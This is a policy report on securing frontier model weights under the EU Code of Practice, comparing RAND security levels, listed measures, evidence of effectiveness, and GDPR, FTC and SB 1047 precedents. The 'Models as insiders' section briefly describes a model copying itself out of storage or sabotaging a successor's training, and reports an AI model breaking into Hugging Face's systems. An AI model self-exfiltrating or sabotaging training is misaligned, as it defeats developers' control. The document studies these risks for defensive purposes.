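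The frameworks also change often. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic turned SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not implement the required protections in time. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

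### Weighing costs and benefits

A company and a regulator may want different levels of security because a theft can cost society more than it costs the company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a security measure costs €40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. If a theft would cost the company €500 million, the measure saves it an average of €15 million a year (0.03 × €500 million), which is less than the measure costs. If the same theft would cost society €5 billion, the measure saves society an average of €150 million a year, which is well above its cost.

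Making the measure more effective would not change the company's decision, because even removing the 5% risk entirely would save it only €25 million. With the original reduction of three percentage points, the measure pays for itself only if a theft costs more than about €1.3 billion. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore reject it, although the public would gain from it. This is the main economic argument for making security a legal duty.

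The expected cost to society of a model's theft is an average over very different outcomes. Most thefts might do the public little harm. But if one theft in a thousand led to a catastrophe that cost €5 trillion, that risk alone would add €5 billion to the expected cost of each theft. An estimate that left out such a catastrophe because it is speculative could miss almost all of the expected harm.

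Commitment 6 concerns systemic risk, so the relevant figure under the Code is the harm to society. A signatory therefore cannot reject a measure merely by showing that it costs more than it saves the company. The Code also does not set a cost-benefit test. In the example, the measure leaves a 2% chance of theft, or an expected loss of €100 million a year. The company would still have to justify that residual risk as acceptable, and might need further measures. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

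### Why the probabilities are hard to estimate

Nobody can measure the 5% and the 2% in this example, and the result depends heavily on them. If the initial chance of theft were 1% instead of 5%, and the measure still removed three-fifths of it, society would save only €30 million a year, which is less than the measure costs. At 20%, the company itself would save €60 million a year and would buy the measure without any law. The company and the public disagree about whether the measure is worth buying only if the initial chance is between about 1.3% and 13%. Informed people's estimates of that chance could easily differ by that much.

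Past thefts are a poor guide to the yearly chance of theft, because most advanced intrusions stay hidden for years. RAND's expert scores don't give that chance either, because they describe a single operation. The yearly chance also depends on the number of attempts, which a developer rarely knows. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 18%.

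Estimates based on the cost of an attack can also mislead. RAND gives the example of someone who prices a way to break into the Chrome browser at $500,000. A state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

Attackers also adapt. If two routes to the weights are equally good and the developer closes one, a determined attacker will take the other, and the chance of theft may barely fall. Estimates that treat each measure separately leave this out, so they usually make individual measures look more effective than they are.

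A developer can still reason with a range of plausible probabilities. If a measure is worth its cost to society across the whole range, the exact number doesn't matter. The RAND scale avoids some of the difficulty by starting from the attackers to be stopped, which is easier to discuss than a yearly probability. But its definitions still depend on a probability, because they use the word "likely" and RAND does not say whether that means stopping 60% of attacks by a given class of attacker or 95%.

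### Should each company set its own goal?

The third draft of the Code, published in March 2025, required signatories to meet at least SL3 or an equivalent. The final version lets each signatory choose the level.

There are good reasons for this flexibility. Companies differ in their models, computing infrastructure and likely attackers, and a fixed list could push them to spend money on measures that do little to protect their systems. RAND acknowledges this danger and notes that general frameworks, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from predefined levels. Writing a level into the Code in 2025 would also have tied the law to 2024 benchmarks that RAND expected would need correction. The Code's principle of proportionality, under which mitigation should match the risk, counts against applying one level to every model, since the models above the legal threshold vary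 widely in capability.

A company could set itself a low security target and then truthfully report that it has met it. RAND warns that, without a shared reference, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. Some other high-risk industries do not rely on self-chosen targets. A separate RAND report on AI developers' security draws lessons from the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, where compliance regimes enforce security standards.

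Because of competition, Anthropic no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses to build protections while its rivals continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The commentator Zvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic should be trying very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do. Whoever is right about Anthropic, competition is a reason to set a common minimum by law, because a company loses less by meeting a requirement that also binds its competitors. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

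The Code does not specify a RAND level, but it still sets a minimum by requiring every Security Goal to cover insiders and non-state attackers, who are roughly the attackers that SL3 should withstand. A company therefore cannot lawfully aim to stop only amateurs and claim to follow the Code. However, the Code has lost the third draft's link to a known list of measures, which would have made it easier to see that a company's protection was too weak.

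The requirement to set a security goal still has two weaknesses. First, the goal must include states only if the company expects them to attack, so a company that wants a cheaper goal can argue that no state is interested in its model. The AI Office can check this claim against other parts of the company's documents, because a model that the company rates as highly dangerous would probably interest a foreign government. Second, the company must name the attackers it aims to stop but need not state how often it expects to succeed. Two companies can both aim to protect against crime syndicates, with one expecting to stop nearly all attempts and the other perhaps half.

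Letting companies set their own security goals is defensible if the AI Office is willing to reject a goal that is too low. The Office receives reports from competing companies, so it can ask one company why it does not expect an attacker that the others do. It could also publish the security level it would normally expect for each kind of capability and let companies argue for exceptions. That would keep the flexibility while making a low goal harder to defend. If the Office accepts whatever goal it receives, the third draft's fixed level would have been better, despite its faults.

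### Can a private company resist a state?

How much security is enough depends on how much a state wants to steal the model. SL4 is meant to withstand a state's standard operations. Meeting its benchmark would slow research and require changes to data centres, but RAND treats it as something a company could do. One important part is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until the chip processes it. This was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

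In a 2024 report, RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible to achieve. It judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5 in the United States, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

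The draft SL5 standard of 2026 leaves several of the obstacles unresolved. A private employer can interview an applicant's references but lacks a government's investigative powers, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can ever be sufficient. Nor do they know whether any long-distance network connection can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Current AI chips also lack some of the necessary protections. On Nvidia's Blackwell, a recent generation, the protection of data in memory still depends on the main processor, and Nvidia's security claims exclude physical attacks. Companies cannot quickly fix this themselves, because chipmakers take years to develop such features.

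A company's own government may also be a threat. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state trying to steal the weights secretly. But it warns that security is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets, where an agency may be able to use state power instead of hacking.

A private company can therefore make theft difficult for a state and may defeat its routine operations, but it cannot credibly promise to stop a top-priority one. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if the systemic risk is acceptable. If theft by a leading state would make the risk unacceptable and no available security would prevent it, the company would have to take another measure, such as removing the dangerous capability or delaying training. Alternatively, it could argue openly that the remaining risk is tolerable.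 A security goal that excludes the strongest states, with reasons given, would be more useful to the AI Office than one that includes them without a realistic plan.

A signatory's framework must estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. The AI Office can compare that date with the long time needed to build the necessary protection. A company that expects to need SL5 in two years but has not yet planned a suitable building will almost certainly be late.

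### When AI finds the flaws

RAND classifies attackers by their people and money, and AI changes what a given amount of money can buy. The most valuable tools for breaking into systems include "zero-days", software flaws that the vendor does not know about and so has not fixed. RAND calls for four independent layers of security at SL4 because leading states have many zero-days. Finding zero-days used to require scarce experts, so weaker attackers could not get most of them.

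This barrier is falling. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August, Axios had reported that another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nevo expects AI to increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

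Under RAND's method, a defence belongs in the lowest level whose attackers can feasibly carry out the attack it counters. If a criminal group can use AI to find flaws that once only a state could find, some defences now in the SL4 benchmark should move down to SL3. The levels' definitions would stay the same, but each level would require more. A developer that implements the 2024 SL3 list today may therefore no longer have SL3 protection.

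The protection needed to meet the Code's minimum can also rise while the wording of a Security Goal stays the same. Every Security Goal must cover criminal groups, and those groups are far more dangerous with a model that finds zero-days than they were in 2024. This change may go unreported, because a company can skip the Code's six-monthly reports if its own model has not changed.

Defenders benefit from AI too. A leading developer usually has its newest model before any outsider does, and can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software first. How much this helps depends on how quickly the developer can make repairs and whether its suppliers do the same. It does little against bribery or a compromised chip, and attackers are likely to turn to people and hardware if the software becomes harder to break. A developer that works only on securing its code may therefore still be easy to steal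 from.

A model that is good at breaking into systems needs stronger security itself, because more people will want to steal it and because it works inside the company's network. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security before it had finished assessing the model. The company strengthened the encryption of model weights, restricted access to networks and tools, added monitoring, and paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

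## Which measures are expected, and what records show that they exist?

A developer needs specific measures to meet the Security Goal it has chosen. Appendix 4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lists 25 measures in five groups: general network security, protection of the weights, protection of the interfaces that people and software use to reach the weights, protection against insiders, and assurance, which is the testing and monitoring that show whether the other measures work.

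The list in Appendix 4 is a minimum, because signatories must implement the measures that their Security Goal requires, "including" those on the list, a word that the Code's glossary defines as introducing the minimum. A company that expects attacks by states will need measures that the list omits, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. Some of these measures may not exist yet. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, noted in August 2025 that nobody had yet developed the measures RAND outlines for SL4 and above.

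### Replacing or omitting a listed measure

The Code lets companies replace the listed measures, and the replacements can protect better. For example, the listed measure against malicious use of portable devices is a policy on removable media. A company that disables the USB ports on its computers probably prevents such use better than one that only forbids memory sticks. Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* describes the listed measures as requirements and doesn't mention that companies may replace them.

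Five of the measures apply only "as appropriate": encrypting stored and transported weights, confidential computing (protecting weights while a model runs), independent external reviews, red-teaming (simulated attacks) and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a signatory must use any of the five that meets this test.

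The objectives also remain in force, so a company that decides against confidential computing must still prevent unauthorised access to weights in use. It is less clear whether it must justify that decision. The company could argue that omitting an inappropriate measure is not a departure from the list and so needs no separate justification. Its Model Report would still have to explain how its other measures meet the Security Goal.

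### General network security

Most measures in the first group would be familiar to the IT department of any large company. Employees log in with a strong password and a second factor, such as a physical key, and do not share accounts. The company identifies each device before letting it join the network. It also checks every request for access, even one from inside its own network, an approach called "zero trust". It filters emails for suspicious links and attachments, keeps guests on a separate network, and installs software updates regularly.

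These measures stop many attackers who rely on a stolen password or on a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. They are much weaker against an attacker who knows of an unfixed flaw, or against an employee with authorized access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security package introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. One control lets only approved programs run on employees' devices. Anthropic claims only that this control and its monitoring software together block less sophisticated malicious software.

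The login system can list the accounts that lack a second factor, and update logs show how long each fix took to reach each machine. A useful record shows the slowest machines separately, because an average can hide them. If 990 servers receive a fix within two days and ten wait 100 days, the average delay is only about three days, but an attacker may need just one of those ten servers.

### Weights in storage

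The second group starts with a secure internal registry of every device and location where the company stores weights. Copies of a widely used model may exist in several data centres, in backups and on cloud partners' servers. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval of access. A registry doesn't prevent copying and may be incomplete, so the company also needs to search its storage for unlisted copies and keep the results. Another listed measure is an alert whenever someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage.

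Encryption at rest scrambles stored files so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can restore them. The Code specifies at least 256-bit security, or about 10^77 possible keys. That is too many to try, so an attacker would have to obtain the key itself. The Code therefore calls for storing keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to keep them secret.

Encryption protects model weights from someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer, but not from a person or program with permission to decrypt them. The company also has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The Code allows decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

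A key-management log records the creation, use, replacement and destruction of each key. It is more useful when a reviewer uses other records to check that each decryption matches a known event, such as a server starting up, and that each server appears in the registry of copies.

The group also covers buildings. Only staff who need to enter a data centre may do so, and the company must regularly inspect the site for unauthorised people and devices. Door logs record whose badge opened a door and when, but not who followed that person in, which is one reason to keep inspection reports as well.

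### Weights in use

While a model runs, its weights are normally readable in the host machine's memory, where administrators could copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The hardware creates an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware also detects tampering with this memory and can prove to an outsider which software it loaded, a process called attestation.

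NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the process for its AI chips, known as GPUs:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a secret signing key into each GPU.
2. When a protected environment starts, the GPU produces a signed report on its own state, and the main processor adds measurements of the software environment.
3. A verification service compares this evidence with known-good values.
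4. If everything matches, the environment can receive the key that decrypts the weights.

Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so an attestation log shows that the approved software started on approved hardware, but not that the software remained secure afterwards.

Confidential computing slows a model down, but often only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of output on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when confidential computing was on.

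Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without protection on one server with eight newer Blackwell GPUs. Protection reduced output by about 1–3% for well-configured models and by 30–40% for unadapted standard software. It slowed training by about 10–13% in most tests. They measured only the protection's effect on performance and did not test whether it would withstand an attack.

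A bigger difficulty is that the largest models may not fit inside one protected area. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each GPU had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight had about 1.46 terabytes. A model with one trillion parameters would fit at one byte per parameter, which requires one terabyte, but at two bytes it would need a second server. In confidential mode, GPUs in different servers must exchange data through the main processors instead of directly. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a model down.

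Newer hardware protects larger groups of GPUs. VentureBeat described NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which covers 72 GPUs, as the first platform to provide this protection across a whole rack. Seventy-two GPUs are enough for much larger models, but the biggest training runs use many thousands and would still have to send data between racks.

Developers can also use this technology on machines they don't own. NVIDIA launched a service called Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets AI developers run models on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* explains that developers operate and verify the environment themselves, so they don't have to trust the owner of the infrastructure.

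The protection has gaps. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that one version, for software containers, does not cover flaws in the application, attacks that make the service unavailable, or networks and storage outside the protected area. A badly written program could therefore leak the weights it is allowed to read. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that physical attacks on these chips have been documented. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can use it to make signatures that look valid.

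This evidence helps to show when confidential computing is "appropriate". A developer whose model fits on one protected server would now struggle to argue that it is too expensive, since it may lose only a few per cent of its output. The cost argument is stronger for large training runs, because a 10–13% slowdown adds roughly $20–26 million to a $200 million run, before any further delay from traffic between servers. A developer that relies on other controls during training still has to show that they prevent unauthorised access.

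### Interfaces to the weights

Researchers need the weights to run experiments, and the software that answers customers' questions must load them. The third group of measures is meant to limit this access. Signatories must explicitly authorise each person and program, require a second login factor, and check the authorisations at least every six months. They must also review the software interfaces for flaws and limit the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface.

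If access is reviewed every six months, an employee who changes jobs the day after a review could keep access they no longer need for almost six months. The record of each review should therefore show its date, which permissions the reviewer removed, and how long each had been unnecessary.

Anthropic's system for controlling access to the weights avoids much of this delay. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. The system cannot stop two employees who work together, and it offers little protection if the second person approves everything. If the log shows that one manager approved all 400 requests within seconds, the control is operating but probably isn't achieving much.

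### Limits on outgoing data

The Code also mentions output rate limits as a way to harden interfaces. Anthropic places a similar limit on network traffic leaving the secure environments that hold its weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a low limit makes copying them slow.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte (eight bits). Its weights then take up 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying them at 10 megabits (10^7 bits) a second takes 8 × 10^5 seconds, or about 9 days. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

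The limit only gives the company more time to notice the theft and stop it. The table below shows how much the extra time helps if the company has the same chance of noticing the transfer on each day it continues. The two daily chances in the table are invented.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Chance of noticing before the copy is complete, at 1% a day | The same, at 10% a day |
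|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 9% | 62% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 61% | Almost 100% |

Even the strictest of these limits leaves the thief a good chance of success if monitoring is weak, and only delays the theft by three months if there is no monitoring. The company must also act quickly once it notices the theft. If its staff receive an alert on the eighth day and take two days to investigate, a thief limited to 10 megabits a second will already have copied the weights.

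A strict limit can also interfere with normal business. A service that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits a second for the text alone. Its operator could not apply a limit of 10 megabits a second, let alone 1, to all its traffic. It would have to separate the systems that hold the weights from those that deliver answers, and monitor the connection between them.

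In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary. It expected them to become low enough over time that stealing the weights without detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. Introducing the limits also required the company to learn what data normally leaves its systems, which made unusual transfers easier to detect. The relevant records are the limits in force at each date, any exceptions, and the time between each alert and the response.

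### Human insiders

The fourth group covers people and models that already have access. For people, the listed measures are background checks and training in recognising and reporting insider threats. The checks also cover anyone who might gain access to the systems that control access to the weights.

A background check can reveal a false identity or a relevant criminal record, but not whether an honest employee will later take a bribe or give in to a threat. The company therefore needs controls that still work when a trusted person turns against it, such as requiring a second approval. For each check, it should record the date, the scope and the decision, and compare these entries with the list of people who have access. It doesn't need to keep every private detail the check uncovered.

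The hardest insiders to stop are those whose jobs involve the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic's package covered threats from employees without access to the systems that process weights, but not from those who had that access or could request it. The Code, published two months later, makes no such exception and includes senior researchers in its definition of insider threats, so a signatory needs measures against them too.

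### Models as insiders

The Code lists sandboxes as a way to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of storage. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, in which a model can run code without reaching the rest of the network. An incorrect setting may leave a connection open, and a model often needs some access to outside tools to do useful work. The company should therefore keep the sandbox's settings, a list of permitted connections, and a log of the model's attempts to use any other connection.

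A model could also sabotage the training of its successor. The listed measure is to check training data for signs of tampering. A company can record a digital fingerprint of each approved data set and compare it with the data that the training run uses. This detects changes made after approval, but not harmful material already in the approved data. METR's template suggests that several people approve any change to training data sets or to the process that collects them.

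The objective is to reduce sabotage in general, but the listed measure does not cover the code that runs training. Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes to its most sensitive code, and a digital signature that ties each change to its author. It also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes. This saves time, but Claude is itself a potential insider threat, so a company that works this way should record which changes a person also reviewed.

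### Assurance

The fifth group includes red-teaming and, for public-facing systems, bug bounties. Signatories must also give outsiders a secure way to report security problems and periodically test the integrity of their personnel, although the Code does not explain how to do this testing.

A red team that gets in has proved that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret because the testers may have lacked the time, skill or permission to try the most promising route. A useful report therefore describes what the testers were allowed to do, how long they had, what they tried, and which attackers they were imitating. It should also show whether the company fixed each weakness and tested the fix. Bug bounties cover less, because the public cannot examine the internal systems that store the model weights.

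Signatories must also install tools that detect suspicious activity on all their networks and devices, and have a security team that responds to the alerts. The tools cannot help if nobody reads the alerts, or if an attack resembles normal work. The alert log should record when each alert appeared, when someone opened it, what that person concluded and what the team did. Thousands of unopened alerts would be evidence that the company has the tools but not enough staff to use them.

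### Existence, operation and effectiveness

Records can support three claims about a control: that it exists, that it operates as intended, and that it would stop or detect an attack. Evidence for one does not establish the next. The table below gives examples.

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it operates | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of weight copies | The registry | Dated entries for new, moved and deleted copies | A search of all storage finds no unlisted copy |
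| Encryption of stored weights | Encryption settings and list of keys | Log that matches each decryption to a purpose | Testers who obtain a stored file cannot read it |
| Confidential computing | Suitable hardware and settings | Attestation result for every start | Altered software fails to obtain the key, and experts fail to extract it |
| Limits on access | List of authorised people and programs | Six-monthly reviews and the resulting removals | Testers without authorisation fail to reach the weights |
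| Limit on outgoing data | The configured limit | Traffic logs and list of exceptions | Staff notice and stop the transfer of a harmless file as large as the weights |
| Background checks | Written policy | A completed check for everyone with access | Hard to test directly |
| Sandbox for models | Isolation settings | Log of permitted and blocked connections | Testers inside the sandbox fail to reach other systems |
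| Monitoring | Tools on every device | Alerts with response times | Staff detect and stop a simulated attack in time |

Evidence in the last column is the most valuable and the hardest to obtain. It also becomes outdated, because a successful test in March is weak evidence about a system that the company rebuilt in June. For safety measures, such as filters on a model's answers, the Code requires signatories to consider whether a measure works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. It covers similar points for security measures less directly, by requiring the safety margin to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in their effectiveness. Changes in effectiveness matter particularly for security now that AI can find software flaws that used to take scarce experts to find.

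Companies often cite certificates, which mostly concern the first two claims. Anthropic lists several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers how well a company's controls operated over a period, and an ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company manages information security systematically. Neither shows that a group of ten professional criminals with €1 million would fail to steal the weights.

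Technical tests can also prove less than they appear to. Help Net Security describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard released by the company OPAQUE, under which weights stay encrypted until the receiving hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The standard's public test suite has 91 checks, which use artificial evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them all shows that the software's logic is correct, but the developer still has to test the hardware it plans to run the model on.

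Exceptions can undermine a control that otherwise works well. If 99 routes to the weights require a second approval and one does not, an attacker will look for that one. Exceptions are common, for instance when an old system cannot support a new login method. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. A reviewer may therefore learn more from a current list of exceptions, with a reason, a responsible person and an end date for each, than from a certificate.

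## How do other laws judge whether security is sufficient?

Data protection and consumer laws have long required companies to have "appropriate" or "reasonable" security, without listing the measures each company needs. A regulator or court decides, usually after a breach, whether a company met that standard. Most of the recent American AI laws instead require a developer to publish its own security plan and follow it. Regulators can reject weak security under a broad standard like "reasonable", but companies cannot always predict what it requires. A company's own plan is easier to enforce, though it may commit the company to too little.

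### "Appropriate" security under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers almost every organisation that handles personal data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, what the organisation does with the data, and how likely and severe any harm to people would be. It gives four examples of suitable measures, none of them compulsory in every case: encrypting data or replacing identifying details with codes, keeping systems confidential and resilient, restoring data after an incident, and regularly testing whether the protection works.

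In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU explained how to apply this standard in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (case C-340/21). Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019 and published data on more than six million people. One of them, VB, sued the agency for the distress of fearing that the data would be misused. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because VB had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether that was right.

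The Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not eliminate it, and an organisation must have the chance to show that its measures were appropriate. A national court must examine those measures in substance by identifying the risks and then deciding whether the type of measures, their content and the way the organisation applied them suited those risks. An organisation has some discretion in choosing measures, but the court may review that choice. The court cannot treat an expert's report as always necessary or always sufficient to settle the matter.

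However, the organisation bears the burden of proof. The Court of Justice based this on the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. If missing records made it impossible to establish whether the tax agency had configured its firewalls properly, the agency would lose under the Court of Justice's approach, whereas VB would lose under the Sofia court's. Even an organisation with excellent security therefore benefits from keeping good records.

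To avoid paying damages, an organisation whose conduct broke the GDPR must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm. Being the victim of a crime is not enough to prove this.

A breach is strong evidence of weak security, but the court was right not to treat it as proof. If four in five serious attacks succeed against weak security and one in ten against strong security, one successful attack raises the chance that security was weak from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. There is still an 11% chance that the organisation had strong security and was unlucky, so it needs an opportunity to explain itself.

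The judgment concerned a claim for damages. To impose a fine, a regulator must also show that the organisation acted intentionally or negligently, as the same court held nine days earlier in *Deutsche Wohnen*. Neither ruling concerns the AI Act, and no case on the Act's requirement of "adequate" protection for models has reached the court yet. A judge hearing one would probably find the reasoning about breaches and appropriate measures useful.

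### How a regulator argued that security was insufficient

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's security rules when it left the EU. In October 2025 the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million under these rules. Capita administers pensions for hundreds of organisations, and in March 2023 attackers stole data on 6.6 million people from the company.

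The attack began when an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's monitoring software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the device, compared with the company's target of one hour. In the meantime, the attackers obtained administrator rights and moved to other parts of the network. About a week after the first intrusion, they copied nearly a terabyte of data, roughly the size of a one-trillion-parameter model's weights stored at one byte per parameter. They then installed ransomware, which locked staff out of the systems.

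The ICO did not argue that Capita's security was inadequate because the attack succeeded. It relied on specific failures:

- Capita had no tiered system of administrator accounts, which would have made it harder for an intruder to move from one part of the network to another. Reviewers had pointed out this weakness at least three times, and Capita had not fixed it.
- The team that handled alerts was understaffed and had missed its response targets for months before the attack.
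- Capita tested some systems that held millions of records only when it first put them into service, and did not share the findings of such tests across the company.

Two of these arguments used Capita's own documents against it. Capita had set the one-hour target and had received the warnings, so it could hardly claim that the ICO was applying a standard it didn't know about. A developer's internal records can be similarly valuable to a regulator. But using records this way also gives companies a reason to avoid setting targets or commissioning tests, because doing so would leave more evidence of their failures. Putting the burden of proof on the company reduces that incentive, since missing records then count against it.

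The ICO originally proposed a fine of £45 million, but reduced it after considering Capita's arguments, its improvements since the attack and its help for the people affected. Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal, so no court tested the ICO's reasoning. The case also concerns an attack that a competent company should have stopped, so it gives little guidance on how much protection is appropriate against a foreign intelligence service.

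### "Reasonable" security in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on data security, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the injury is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC treats unreasonably poor security as an unfair practice.

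The hotel company Wyndham challenged this approach after hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers stole payment card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that the FTC could not punish it for breaking a standard that the agency had never spelled out.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that Wyndham was not entitled to a detailed list of required security measures. Fair notice of the law required only that the company could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair. The court read the statute as calling for a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security with the cost of stronger security. It acknowledged that some cases would be borderline and held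 that companies must accept some uncertainty.

The FTC accused Wyndham of obvious failures: using no firewalls at critical points, leaving some customer files unencrypted and letting some users keep default passwords. The court said that after the second attack, at the latest, Wyndham should have realised that a court might find against it. But the court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, and Wyndham settled that December without paying a fine. The judgment therefore gives the FTC broad authority over obvious failures but offers little guidance on a company that took most of the usual precautions and omitted an expensive one.

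*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) concerned the next step, when the regulator tells a company what to do. LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered it to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

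The appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the FTC's order against LabMD. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security had been unfair, but found the order too vague to enforce. To explain why, it imagined a later hearing at which the FTC accuses LabMD of disobeying the order by leaving out some measure. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs the measure, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order gives the judge no way to decide between them, so the judge would end up designing the company's security over a series of such hearings.

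The FTC needs enforceable orders because it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties only when the company disobeys an order. In 2020, the agency announced that it had begun writing more specific orders, which require measures such as yearly employee training, access controls and encryption.

The two judgments are compatible. *Wyndham* allows a legislature to impose a general duty of reasonable security, while *LabMD* requires an agency to be specific when it orders a particular company to improve. AI regulation could work the same way, with a broad standard in the law and orders that list exactly which measures a developer is missing. To write such an order, the regulator would need to understand the developer's systems well, which may be beyond a small agency.

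### SB 1047

California's legislature tried to apply a reasonableness standard to AI developers in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some models fine-tuned from them. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". These had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and well-funded attackers such as state hacking groups. Developers would therefore have had to consider state attackers in their plans.

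The bill would have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would meet this standard. The protocol's requirements would have needed to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to readily determine whether the developer had followed them. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have signed a yearly statement to California's Attorney General. The statement would have assessed the risk that the protocol might be insufficient even if the developer followed it, and described how the signatory had verified compliance.

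The bill also listed four factors, none of them conclusive, for courts to consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. They were the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated and documented risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models.

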